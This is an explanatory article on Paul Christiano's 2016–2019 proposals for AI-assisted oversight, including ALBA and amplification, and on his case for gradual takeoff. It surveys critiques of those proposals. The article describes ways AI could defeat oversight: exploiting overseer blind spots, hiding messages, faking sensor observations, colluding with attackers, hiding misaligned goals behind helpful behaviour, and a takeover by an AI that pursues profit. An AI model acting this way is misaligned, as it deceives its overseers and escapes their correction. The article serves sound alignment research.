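# Paul Christiano's case for gradual AI takeoff and his proposals for AI-assisted oversight, 2016–2019

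## Takeoff speed, the oversight problem and the people involved

Paul Christiano is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Between 2016 and 2019, first as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and then at OpenAI, he wrote about two subjects that people often discuss together. He forecast that powerful AI would arrive through a series of steadily better systems rather than in one great leap. He also looked for ways to train AI on work too hard for people to judge unaided, by having other AI systems help them. The main results of that search were ALBA, a plan from 2016; iterated amplification, which grew out of ALBA; and debate, which Geoffrey Irving developed with Christiano and Dario Amodei.

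Gradual progress would suit these oversight proposals. If each AI system is only a little stronger than the last, people can use last year's system to help check this year's, whereas a sudden leap could leave nobody able to do the checking. But a method can suit gradual progress without needing it, and an author can rely on an assumption without stating it. The open questions are whether the proposals depended on expecting gradual progress and whether their authors said so.

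### How people train a model, and where their judgement runs out

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these a little at a time so that the model's outputs do better on some measure. In supervised learning, the measure is how close the outputs are to example answers that somebody has already written. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of example answers. The model acts and receives a number, such as the score in a video game, and training shifts the parameters towards behaviour that received a higher reward.

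Most useful work has no score. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply, so developers turn to human judgement. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and three colleagues described one way to do this. People watch two short clips of a model's behaviour and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by giving each clip a score r, such that

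P(people prefer a to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If clip a scores one point more than clip b, the formula predicts that people will choose a about 73% of the time. If a scores two points more, the figure rises to about 88%. The original model then trains using these predicted scores, which it can receive far more often than any person could give verdicts.

In the formula, r measures only what the judges would pick. There is no separate term for whether they are right, which does no harm as long as people can tell good work from bad.

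Christiano's own example of a task where people cannot sensibly compare two answers was urban planning. They can compare two layouts for a bus station, but the things that matter most in a plan for a whole city, such as whether housing stays affordable or the drains cope with a very bad storm, may take decades to show. The judges will still pick a plan, but they will go by the drawings, the confidence of the accompanying text and the resemblance to cities they already like. Training then favours plans that look good to judges. Further training can make this worse, since a more capable model finds more ways to please the judges without improving the plan. Scoring plans by their results would avoid this, but training needs thousands of scores, and each one would require building a city at a cost of billions of dollars and waiting a generation.

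The overseer is the person or system that judges a model's behaviour and so supplies its training signal. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the overseer and the model. The oversight problem is that, once this gap is wide enough, the training signal rewards behaviour that looks good to the overseer, whether or not it is good.

A milder version of the problem was already familiar in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, listed five practical research problems, one of which concerned goals that take too long to check often. In that case, a person could judge the work properly given a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. Christiano's proposals aimed at the harder case, in which those hours would not be enough. They all give the overseer AI assistance, so that the overseer's ability can rise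 along with the model's.

Developers could in principle stop at the level people can judge, but Christiano thought this would be unstable because it would last only as long as everyone with access to AI agreed to hold back. He was less sure how bad the problem would be. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, he put the odds that there was a serious alignment problem at about two to one. He guessed that failure to align AI would reduce the future's expected value by about a tenth, and added that he had made the number up. He hoped to learn from stronger systems, among other things, how often they would acquire knowledge that a simple overseer lacked and training would then exploit the difference to produce bad outcomes.

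### Slow takeoff does not mean distant takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest influence to transforming the world. In a fast takeoff, one system or group jumps far ahead of everything before it, and the world just before the jump may look fairly ordinary. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued instead that weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful AI exists. He called this slow takeoff and defined it by how quickly the world economy doubles. His main argument is that someone will usually develop a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone develops the technology itself.

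The word "slow" has caused a good deal of confusion because it describes how long takeoff lasts but seems to describe when it begins. Christiano estimated the two separately in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. He gave AI that makes most human work much faster a 5% to 10% chance of arriving within ten years, perhaps 25% within twenty and 50% within forty. He was more confident about what would follow, and his best guess was that AI would take one to five years to go from having doubled human productivity to having made human labour obsolete.

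So even the "slow" view leaves only about as much time as a parliamentary term. Christiano noted that people who worry about alignment considered this a long estimate. He thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading advocate of the fast view, would see a good chance of the same change taking only a month. Bergal's *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* quotes Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, as saying that slow takeoff is "not necessarily slow in calendar time" and that "gradual" comes closer to the meaning.

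### Smooth training, a smooth frontier and time to respond

People who say that AI progress will be gradual, or continuous, may mean any of three things, and one of these can be true while another is false.

Smooth training means that within a single project, ability rises steadily as developers add computing power, data or parameters, so they can choose how strong the next model will be. A cautious team could then train a slightly stronger model, check it with the help of the previous one, and repeat the process. A smooth frontier means that across the world, each leading AI system is only somewhat better than the one before. Time to respond means that researchers and governments have enough months or years to act between the warning signs and the danger.

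A company could work in secret for three years and train twenty models, each a little stronger than the last, but release only the twentieth. Its engineers would see gradual progress, while outsiders would see a sudden jump because the newest public system would be far ahead of its rivals. A safety method that uses the nineteenth model to help check the twentieth could work well inside that company, even though most people would say the world had just had a fast takeoff.

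Overall progress can also be smooth when individual skills appear suddenly. Suppose that one skill, such as finding the flaw in a long proof, stays near zero as models grow and then appears all at once. If hundreds of skills have thresholds like this at different model sizes, average capability can still rise gradually. That doesn't help developers whose oversight method depends on that one skill, because they can't get a model that has it only in part.

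Gradual progress may also leave very little time to respond. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a commentary on a forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares it to Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart barely differ in height but skiing down is still dangerous. Davidson forecast about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. That forecast doesn't require a sudden jump, but a government that takes two years to pass a law would have time for only one attempt, perhaps two.

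These differences matter because each safety plan depends on some kinds of gradual progress more than others. A plan that makes each finished model part of the next overseer needs smooth or nearly smooth training, and could in principle work without the other kinds. People who plan to monitor systems in use and fix the method when something goes wrong need time to respond. The smooth frontier matters less directly. It tends to go with close competition, in which a safety method that makes AI much slower or more expensive gives the lead to developers who don't use it. Christiano cared a great deal about this disadvantage. In *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, Bergal (2019) reports that he disagreed with MIRI partly because he wanted aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI would settle for a narrower system that did not destroy the world.

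A bare statement that a proposal "assumes gradual progress" could therefore be true in one of these senses and false in another.

### The authors and the dates

Christiano came to alignment from theoretical computer science. In *Team update*, a notice about new arrivals at OpenAI, Brockman introduced him as a Berkeley doctoral student who had written extensively about AI safety and won prizes at STOC, a leading theory conference. He had already published ALBA in February 2016. MIRI's June 2016 newsletter reported that he had joined OpenAI as an intern, though *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from the same month, still listed his affiliation as UC Berkeley. Amodei was then at Google Brain, Google's machine-learning research group, and moved to OpenAI soon afterwards, as another OpenAI *Team update* records.

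Christiano started working full-time at OpenAI in January 2017, according to his website. That date is consistent with *Team update*, in which OpenAI welcomed him among the former interns when its staff numbered 45, and with a February newsletter in which MIRI (2017) called him an OpenAI researcher. His dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (Christiano, 2017), is dated spring 2017, so he took the job a few months before he finished his doctorate. Filan gives the opposite order in his introduction to the 2021 interview, but the records from the time are better evidence.

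Two essays from late 2016 continued the work begun in ALBA. *Prosaic AI alignment* was about powerful AI built with known machine-learning methods, and *Capability amplification* was about making a decision-maker more capable than the people it starts from. *Benign model-free RL* followed, and MIRI's April 2017 newsletter listed it as new (MIRI, 2017).

The 2018 papers had several authors, which matters when attributing their assumptions. In *Publications*, a list of his own papers, Christiano credits *AI safety via debate* to Irving, Christiano and Amodei, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, which tested iterated amplification, to Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei. He explains there that machine-learning papers tend to name the largest contributor first and the manager last, although OpenAI's papers of that time presented the work of a whole team. By that convention,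 debate was mainly Irving's project and amplification mainly Christiano's.

Ajeya Cotra, who later wrote a report with Christiano on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, was not an author of either paper. She wrote *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a short explanation of Christiano's scheme, so any statement there about the pace of progress is in her words and not necessarily his. It was out by 16 March 2018, when Yudkowsky wrote a critique that drew on it. MIRI (2018) published the critique in May with Christiano's replies.

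Christiano did his 2016–2019 work before he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit with which readers sometimes associate it. He left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and announced ARC on 27 April in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021). In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, he said that he left mainly because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and that he would probably have gone sooner if Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team.

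| Date | Text | Authors | Christiano's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | *ALBA* | Christiano | Doctoral student, UC Berkeley |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Amodei and colleagues | UC Berkeley; intern at OpenAI |
| Late 2016 | *Prosaic AI alignment*; *Capability amplification* | Christiano | UC Berkeley |
| By April 2017 | *Benign model-free RL* | Christiano | OpenAI |
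| 2017 | *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* | Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three others | OpenAI |
| 24 February 2018 | *Takeoff speeds* | Christiano | OpenAI |
| By 16 March 2018 | *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* | Cotra | OpenAI |
| May 2018 | *AI safety via debate* | Irving, Christiano, Amodei | OpenAI |
| 19 May 2018 | Critique of Christiano's approach, with his replies | Yudkowsky | OpenAI |
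| October 2018 | *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* | Christiano, Shlegeris, Amodei | OpenAI |
| 11 September 2019 | Summary of the August interview | Bergal | OpenAI |

Christiano wrote *Takeoff speeds* two years after ALBA. He may well have held the same view of progress in 2016, but any evidence that he based ALBA on it has to come from ALBA itself, not from the later essay.

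## ALBA: the February 2016 plan to train AI in small steps

ALBA rests on an assumption about gradual progress, which Christiano stated in the post that introduced the plan. The assumption concerns the developer's learning algorithm, not the speed of AI progress in the wider world.

### Agents and overseers

Before ALBA, Christiano had been working on approval-directed agents, which take whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. The quality of these ratings limits how well the agent can perform, so it needs a very smart overseer. Christiano proposed building one in stages, as described in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself. The new agent can then oversee a slightly smarter one, and this repeats until the available technology limits further progress.

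ALBA turns this idea into a definite procedure with two series of decision-makers. The agents A¹, A² and so on up to Aᴺ are fast. The overseers B⁰, B¹ and so on up to Bᴺ⁻¹ are slow but more capable. (The raised numbers are labels, not powers.) B⁰ is a human being, and from there the procedure alternates between two steps:

- In the training step, overseer Bⁿ⁻¹ rates the actions of a new agent, Aⁿ, and reinforcement learning adjusts Aⁿ until its actions earn high ratings.
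- In the bootstrapping step, the developer turns Aⁿ into the next overseer, Bⁿ, by giving it far more time and letting it call on many copies of itself.

So the human trains A¹, many copies of A¹ make up B¹, B¹ trains A², and so on.

Each agent learns to maximise the rating of its present action rather than the total of its future ratings. For example, an agent booking travel might choose a refundable ticket in case the meeting moves, because the overseer considered that possibility when rating earlier bookings. Any long-range judgement in the agent's behaviour has to come from the overseer, which is why so much of ALBA is devoted to improving the overseers.

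The overseers are too slow to rate every decision, so Christiano proposed sending them only the most informative ones. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016), an article for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which had funded the research, gives an example. If a phone interrupts a call with a calendar alert and has never done anything similar, an evaluator studies that case, and the phone then applies the lesson to other calls.

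Christiano also wrote the scheme as a program, *alba*, mainly to force himself to be precise. It shows in detail how bootstrapping might work. An agent receives a question as text and can put sub-questions to fresh copies of itself, which reply and keep no memory of the exchange. An agent deciding whether a town should build a bypass could ask one copy to forecast the traffic and another to estimate the cost, and each of those could divide its question further. The program has only stand-ins for the powerful learning algorithms the real scheme would need. One version does run. It stores a person's answers and asks the person again whenever something new comes up, but Christiano warned that users would struggle to get anything out of it. He also wrote that ALBA still had "deal-breaking problems" and would definitely not be aligned if somebody used it with powerful AI.

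### The throttle and the two lemmas

A good learning algorithm could easily produce an agent more capable than its overseer, especially in the first round, when the overseer is one person. ALBA therefore includes a throttle, a constant c that limits each learner's capability. The developer sets a separate value for each agent (c¹ for A¹, c² for A², and so on). Christiano assumed that performance "should scale up continuously with c", and he let successive values rise "extremely slowly".

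The case for ALBA's safety consists of two lemmas, or intermediate results, that take turns:

- The oversight lemma covers training. If Bⁿ⁻¹ is aligned and smarter than Aⁿ, then Aⁿ is aligned.
- The bootstrapping lemma covers the construction of overseers. If Aⁿ is aligned, then Bⁿ is aligned too, and it is smarter than the next agent, Aⁿ⁺¹.

The two lemmas together support an argument by induction. The human B⁰ counts as aligned, and the developer sets c¹ low enough to keep A¹ below human ability. The oversight lemma then implies that A¹ is aligned, and the bootstrapping lemma implies that B¹ is aligned and smarter than A². The oversight lemma then applies to A², and so on up to Aᴺ. Christiano offered both lemmas as plausible claims and hadn't proved either. Both depend on words such as "aligned" and "smarter", which have no agreed formal definition.

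The last part of the bootstrapping lemma, that Bⁿ is smarter than Aⁿ⁺¹, relies on continuity. The developer controls how strong Aⁿ⁺¹ is by setting the throttle, c. If performance rises continuously with c, some setting will always make the next agent better than the last but still weaker than its overseer, but there may be no such setting if performance jumps.

B¹, which consists of many copies of A¹ working for a long time, should be stronger than A², as the oversight lemma requires, even though a single copy of A¹ is weaker. Popular accounts can obscure this condition. Davey describes a less capable System 1 evaluating a more capable System 2, which is correct for a single copy of A¹, but the lemma's requirement applies to B¹. *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides by Christiano (2017), lists "Expert must train weaker agent" first among the problems that still needed solutions.

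### A worked example

For example, suppose a single score measures ability and the human scores 100. The developer sets the throttle so that A¹ scores 80. Bootstrapping multiplies an agent's score by 1.5, so B¹ scores 120. The developer can then let A² reach 100, which is still well below the score of its overseer, B¹.

| Round | Overseer's score | New agent's score | Next overseer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
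| 1 | 100 (the human) | 80 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 150 | 125 | 187.5 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 156 | 234 |
| 22 | 10,408 | 8,674 | 13,010 |

Each agent is 25% more capable than the one before, and no agent overtakes its overseer. It takes 21 steps to produce an agent a hundred times as capable as A¹ (ln 100 / ln 1.25 ≈ 20.6).

The argument fails if the learning algorithm isn't continuous. Suppose one throttle setting produces an agent that scores 80 and the next produces one that scores 240, with nothing in between. In the second round, B¹, which scores 120, has to train an agent twice as capable as itself. The oversight lemma no longer applies, so there is no reason to believe that A² is aligned, although it might still be harmless. Bootstrapping A² would give an overseer that scores 360, but the bootstrapping lemma guarantees an aligned overseer only if the agent was already aligned,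 so the induction stops at A².

The developer's only way out is to bootstrap A¹ harder. If enough copies and enough time could multiply its score by four, B¹ would score 320 and could oversee an agent that scored 240. More generally, if bootstrapping multiplies ability by a and training multiplies it by g from one agent to the next, the overseer stays ahead as long as a is greater than g. ALBA can therefore work without perfect continuity, as long as each jump in training is smaller than the gain from bootstrapping. In 2016, though, nobody knew how large that gain was, and if it is small, the training steps must be small too.

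ALBA's steps all take place within one project, and neither the algorithm nor either lemma depends on rival developers, release dates or calendar time. A laboratory could therefore use ALBA even in a fast takeoff, provided that it could limit its learning algorithm to below human level and then raise that limit gradually.

The procedure would take time, however. If every round took a month, the 21 steps in the example would take nearly two years, while a rival who ran the same algorithm at full strength would have the strongest agent within a month or so. A slower or more cooperative world would make it much easier for a developer to use ALBA with care. These conditions affect whether people would follow the procedure, but the induction doesn't rely on them.

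### What a smarter overseer can miss

Christiano identified a weakness in the oversight lemma that remains even when the throttle works perfectly. While choosing an action, the agent may notice something that the overseer missed. The overseer's rating then doesn't account for it, so the agent can earn a high score for an action that the overseer would have rejected with full information. Alignment researchers call this the informed oversight problem.

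A month after ALBA appeared, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, stated the problem carefully in *Informed oversight* (2016). In Taylor's set-up, a strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A. B cares about some measure of value, U. A produces an output y and receives the reward B(y), B's estimate of U(y). If A cannot predict the errors in that estimate, it can do no better than to aim for outputs that really are valuable. But A may have had thoughts that B never had, and so may know where the estimate is wrong.

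One of Taylor's examples uses a Sudoku puzzle with several solutions. A must submit part of a grid that can be completed correctly, so it solves the whole puzzle and submits a piece of its solution. B is the better solver but mostly finds different solutions, so it can't tell whether A's piece belongs to a correct one. B therefore can't reward A more for a good piece than for a bad one.

In another example, B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. Since B can't detect the messages, it has to give every cat picture the same score. Taylor used plagiarism to make the same point in a talk that year, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A system that people reward for good stories might copy one, because copying a story can be easier than recognising a copy.

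The simplest version relies on a one-way function, a calculation that anyone can do but nobody can feasibly reverse. B wants a string of digits that the function produces from an input beginning 111. A only has to choose such an input and run the function. The resulting string looks random to B, who can't work out which input produced it.

This last example matters for ALBA because small steps don't help with it. An overseer can't reverse the function whether it scores 120 or 1,200. The lemma treats ability as a single quantity, but the overseer needs to know everything relevant that the agent knows. Christiano was aware of this difference, and in March 2017 he treated two levels of capability as generally incomparable, with each agent better at some things. B¹ could then be ahead of A² overall and still not know something A² had learned in training. A smaller step probably makes such gaps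 rarer, since A² has less opportunity to learn things that B¹ doesn't know, but it doesn't rule them out.

It would help if the overseer could see how the agent arrived at its output, because B could then check A's solved Sudoku instead of guessing from a fragment. Taylor objected that this requires B to understand something about A's internal structure, and wanted a solution that would work for almost any kind of agent. In *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, Taylor attributed part of the problem to the number of strategies that look good to the overseer. If some of these are bad, the agent may choose a bad one more or less arbitrarily, without intending to deceive. The problem later became a research topic in its own right, and Taylor and colleagues (2016) included it among eight open problems in aligning machine-learning systems.

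### Small steps and rare errors

Small steps also require more levels, and errors can grow at each one. Suppose an overseer combines ten decisions by copies of the agent below it, and a single bad decision spoils the result. If the agent goes wrong 1% of the time, the overseer goes wrong about 10% of the time. If the next agent inherits that rate, the overseer built from it goes wrong about 63% of the time. Even an error rate of one in a trillion would grow to about 10% after eleven levels, and the example above has 22.

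In October 2016 Christiano proposed bringing the errors back down with what he called reliability amplification. Three copies of an agent discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and all three vote. If each copy fails independently 1% of the time, two or more will fail in about 0.03% of cases. When only one fails, the other two can outvote it, as long as they recognise each other's proposals as sound.

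That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Ordinary computers correct errors by repeating a calculation and taking the majority answer, but a decision, unlike a calculation, may have many right answers. If 99 answers are good and one is bad, three working copies may each prefer a different good answer. Unless they can also agree on which answers are good, the vote is no better than a random choice and the error rate stays at 1%. The copies also need to be of roughly equal ability, because a faulty copy that is much smarter may persuade the others to accept a proposal whose flaw they can't see. A sudden jump in ability would therefore threaten ALBA's error correction as well as its oversight.

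Voting also takes time that the copies could have spent on the problem, which makes the group less capable. Bootstrapping has the opposite effect, raising ability and lowering reliability. Christiano worked out when the two together would still produce a gain. Say that one round of bootstrapping adds Δ′ to ability and multiplies the error rate by R′, while one round of voting subtracts Δ from ability and divides the error rate by R. Keeping the error rate level then takes log R′ / log R rounds of voting for each round of bootstrapping, so ability rises overall only if

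Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

In an invented example, each round of bootstrapping adds 20 points and makes errors ten times as common, while each round of voting subtracts 10 points. If a round of voting cuts errors a hundredfold, half a round is enough to offset each round of bootstrapping, and the net gain is 15 points. If it only halves errors, returning them to their original rate takes 3.3 rounds and subtracts 33 points, so the agents get worse. Christiano thought it quite plausible that real systems would meet the condition but called it far from certain.

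He also pointed out that training on ratings itself gives some protection against an overseer's mistakes. If an overseer gives a wildly wrong rating 1% of the time, the average rating of a terrible action rises by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent should still learn to avoid it. An agent that imitates its overseer would learn the mistakes too.

A hundredfold improvement takes 21 steps if each agent is 25% better than the last, 49 steps if each is 10% better, and 463 if each is 1% better. If each step carries a separate 0.1% risk of producing a misaligned agent, the total risk is about 2% for 21 steps and 37% for 463. Smaller steps should each be safer, but moving from gains of 25% to gains of 1% requires about 22 times as many steps, so it reduces the total risk only if it cuts the risk per step at least 22-fold. Nobody had measured how risk varies with step size, so the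 instruction to raise c "extremely slowly" could in principle be bad advice.

Using many levels also adds training time. In March 2017 Christiano calculated that if each agent takes a fifth as long to train as the next, all the earlier agents together add 25% to the training time of the last one. This assumes large steps between agents. If training time is proportional to ability and each agent is 25% more capable than the one before, each takes 80% as long to train as its successor, and the earlier agents together add almost four times the training time of the last one.

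Christiano hoped to avoid the expense by merging the whole sequence into one agent that would train continuously and help to generate its own ratings. But he noted that this would create a serious problem for any approach that relied on throttling. Developers can make sure that ability improves gradually when the agents are separate. He saw no straightforward way to do this with a single agent, so merging them would give up the control that the continuity assumption was meant to provide.

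### Armstrong's objection: aligned until it becomes powerful

The informed oversight problem and the build-up of errors both concern ways a step might go wrong. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong argued in *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* that the result could be a disaster even if every step went right.

Armstrong asked readers to imagine a reward that perfectly matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances, and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. The human trains A¹ on this reward, the overseer built from A¹ passes it on to A², and so on. At some point an agent becomes powerful enough to take over, and it does so with its overseer's full agreement because both have the same objective. It then maximises the reward by pushing the world into circumstances that nobody considered, where the reward no longer matches human happiness. Armstrong blamed the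 increase in capacity, since no agent's goal had drifted. The reward was flawed from the first round, but the flaw did no harm while the agents were weak. He concluded that it makes little sense to call an agent "aligned" without saying how powerful it is, and ALBA's induction uses the term without that qualification.

Christiano replied that by "aligned" he meant that an agent is doing its best to do what people want. If agent N chooses a goal for agent N+1, and people can plainly see that the goal conflicts with their interests, then agent N hasn't done its best. He accepted that this might happen anyway, for instance because agent N didn't know how to tell its successor to leave humans in control. But he regarded these as separate problems to work on, and didn't think they made the concept incoherent.

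Another participant thought that Armstrong had misdescribed the scheme. Each overseer is supposed to give better feedback than the one before because it has considered more consequences, so the reward should improve at each step. The agents also maximise only their immediate ratings, so they should be incompetent wherever their overseer is, and a skilful takeover in unfamiliar situations would be unlikely.

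Armstrong wasn't persuaded, and the discussion narrowed to how agents behave in situations unlike their training. Christiano said this difficulty would arise even with a perfect reward, so it was part of the general problem of making machine learning reliable. Armstrong answered that if nothing was wrong with the reward, ALBA seemed needlessly complicated.

Christiano's definition does answer the charge of incoherence, because weak and strong assistants can both be trying to help. But it also makes the induction more demanding, because agents have to keep trying to help when they face choices that no earlier agent had. Christiano acknowledged this when he explained that "aligned" was supposed to hold for every input, not just everyday ones. He called it "another interesting question" whether anyone could train an agent to that standard.

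Armstrong restated the objection more exactly in 2018 in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of ALBA's successor. Let T[n] be the tasks that agent n works on and P[n] the courses of action open to it. He was willing to believe that some process could ensure that agent n+1 is as safe as agent n on the tasks T[n] with the options P[n]. But agent n+1 is meant to do more than agent n, so it has to be safe on T[n+1] with the options P[n+1], and safety on the old tasks with the old options doesn't establish that.

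One of Armstrong's examples suggests that small steps don't always help here, even though T[n+1] barely differs from T[n]. In his example, an agent that moves boxes behaves as intended as long as it can't look more than 16 moves ahead. Letting it look 17 moves ahead is about as small a step as a developer could take, yet it makes the agent misbehave. Behaviour may therefore change suddenly even when the throttle makes ability rise smoothly.

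### Taylor's objections: learning only, and hard to test

Taylor had left MIRI by the time *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda* was published, which was no later than August 2017. It credits ALBA with greatly improving Taylor's understanding of alignment but describes the plan as seriously incomplete.

One of Taylor's complaints was that ALBA only works on systems that get their abilities by learning from feedback, while powerful AI might get them in other ways. Engineers might copy the structure of the human brain without fully understanding it, let agents evolve in a large simulated world, or write a program that reasons according to explicit rules. ALBA offers no method for building an aligned equivalent of such a system. The throttle has the same limitation, because c is a property of a learning algorithm, and a program that reasons by logic may have no similar setting.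 Christiano agreed that AI has other sources of ability, but he considered learning the most important one at the time and the most dangerous. When he tried to analyse the alternatives, he usually got stuck on the learning inside them.

Taylor's other complaint was that researchers couldn't easily find out whether ALBA would work. Its safety depends on bootstrapping, informed oversight and red teams, which are people or programs that search for situations in which an agent misbehaves. Taylor granted that each of these might plausibly succeed, but proving anything about them would require a mathematical model of how people with limited time and intelligence reason, and no suitable model existed. Without one, researchers who find the plan plausible have very little to do next.

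Christiano expected to analyse the schemes without any model of human reasoning. He aimed for an argument based on plausible assumptions about the world, with very good evidence for them. The continuity assumption could reasonably be tested this way, since a developer can train models at many settings of c and plot the results. The bootstrapping lemma is much harder to test, because it concerns whether a group of copies stays aligned as it becomes more capable than the people who would have to check it. Christiano expected to change the approach many more times, but he did not expect to be left with arguments as weak as the ones he had in 2017.

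## Research standards of 2016–2017: ordinary machine learning, competitive and scalable methods

Taylor complained that ALBA covered only systems that learn. Christiano had already explained why he accepted that limit in his essay *Prosaic AI alignment* (19 November 2016). He considered what would happen if people built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, without any new idea about how intelligence works. They would use existing methods with much more computing power and a great deal of engineering. He called this prosaic AGI and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

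### Why plan for prosaic AI

Christiano expected a superhuman system of this kind to come from reinforcement learning, since other known methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance. His example was a company run entirely by software that had learned to maximise profit. While the software is weak, the shareholders benefit, provided they control its hardware and reward signal, and the law restrains it as it restrains other companies. A much stronger version could influence governments or extort money, and its owners and the police might be unable to stop it. Nobody knew how to train the software to pursue what the shareholders wanted instead of a numerical proxy.

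An agreement to use only weakened systems would be unstable, because a few defectors with very powerful AI might quickly overtake everyone else. Christiano thought humanity could probably handle this situation, but with a significant risk of failure. He considered it especially risky if AI progress was "surprisingly rapid", alignment proved surprisingly hard, politics was tense, or development was fragmented.

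Christiano argued that researchers should start early because building prosaic AGI would teach them little about how to align it. They could already write a program that might become a superhuman learner, given enough computing power and adjustment, but they had no comparable program for any alignment proposal. Having the AI to work with might make them several times more efficient, but they might still not know where to begin.

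Researchers also had only a limited amount to gain by waiting for technical details. Suppose an alignment method must suit the AI's basic design, and the most likely design has a 40% chance of being the right one. Researchers who work only on that design have a 40% chance of doing useful work. Knowing the right design in advance would make them at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as productive.

Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He thought that someone asked in 1990 for a concrete way AGI might work could reasonably have given the same group of methods a 10% to 20% chance, and that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well since then.

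He could still treat prosaic AGI as a top priority at that probability because he also guessed that an hour of alignment work mattered perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years, when fewer people would have had time to work on the problem. Prosaic AGI was much more likely in those early cases. If, for example, AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and half of the early cases but none of the later ones are prosaic, then prosaic AGI has a probability of only 10%. Counting the early cases ten times raises its share of the total importance to about 36%.

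### Known methods can still produce sudden progress

This argument depends on AI possibly arriving soon, whether or not it arrives gradually. The essay's only direct remark about pace is the warning about surprisingly rapid progress, so Christiano had considered prosaic AI that arrived fast. The word "surprisingly" suggests he expected slower progress, but he didn't make that expectation a premise.

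Familiar methods can produce a jump if a developer suddenly runs them with far more computing power, such as a thousand times what anyone had tried before. Christiano listed a large "hardware overhang" among the things that would make the situation riskier. The term refers to existing computing power that AI developers could turn to as soon as they had a use for it. Such an overhang could allow a fast takeoff without any new ideas about intelligence.

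AI could also be non-prosaic and still develop without a jump in capability. If researchers needed fifty new insights, and each made AI 5% more capable, the result would be about 11 times as capable as the starting point (1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5).

Prosaic AI makes it easier to believe that systems will improve smoothly in training, because developers already know how to vary the size of a model and the length of its training. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the most advanced systems will improve smoothly over time, which also depends on who has the computers and what they keep secret. It gives almost no support to the hope that governments will have time to respond.

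People with different views about takeoff also planned for machine learning. MIRI, where Yudkowsky argued for fast takeoff, had its own research programme on learned systems, and Taylor and colleagues required solutions to work on systems far more capable than those of 2016. They rejected methods that depend on the AI failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. In support, they cited a 2015 text by Christiano about the gap that would otherwise open between what machine learning could do safely and what it could do efficiently.

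### A safe version of each kind of AI

In slides from January 2017, Christiano described a research method based on this concern. A researcher picks a "benchmark AI", some way of building powerful AI without regard to safety, and lists its ingredients, such as a learning algorithm. The researcher then tries to build an "aligned analog" from the same ingredients. Christiano wanted the analog to be aligned, to be nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and to remain both as the ingredients improve. ALBA was his attempt at an aligned analog of one kind of reinforcement learning, and he noted that every other kind of AI posed a separate problem.

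If researchers succeeded, developers would have no reason to prefer the unsafe version. If researchers failed, some developers would "skimp" on alignment, unaligned AI would gain influence, and society would have a legal and political problem whose difficulty depended on how close the researchers had come to succeeding.

In March 2018 Christiano described in detail one benchmark, a system with three parts that train side by side. The first learns to choose actions by searching ahead through possible sequences, much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, searches through moves. The second learns to predict what the AI will observe as a result. The third is a reward model that scores each sequence of actions and observations. He thought such a system might decisively outcompete humans if its networks were very powerful.

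He then looked for ways it would go wrong. People score what the observations show them, and faking the observations may be much easier than improving the world. Watching the AI's actions would help only while people could follow its plans. Even a system with only human-level ability could secretly cooperate with an outside attacker who tampers with a sensor, and people would struggle to notice.

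A second danger would remain even if the scores were right. Many different networks can do well in training, including some that have the wrong goals and behave helpfully because that serves those goals. In unfamiliar conditions, many AI systems might fail together, and people might be unable to recover.

Christiano believed that his research had a chance of producing an AI that was nearly as good as this benchmark and did nothing terrible. It would need advances in reliability and in amplification, which uses many copies of an AI assistant to strengthen an overseer, and neither could add much overhead. These failures can happen even if the benchmark arrives gradually, and they become more serious as the system becomes more capable, whether that takes a month or twenty years.

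### Secure: the standard that anticipates acceleration

Christiano (2017) turned these aims into general standards in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, an essay of 6 February. He wanted research on making systems reliable, learning what people want, and extending human judgement through amplification. He called the third area almost completely empty. In all three areas he wanted methods that were secure, competitive and scalable, and he thought most research programmes were very unlikely to produce such methods.

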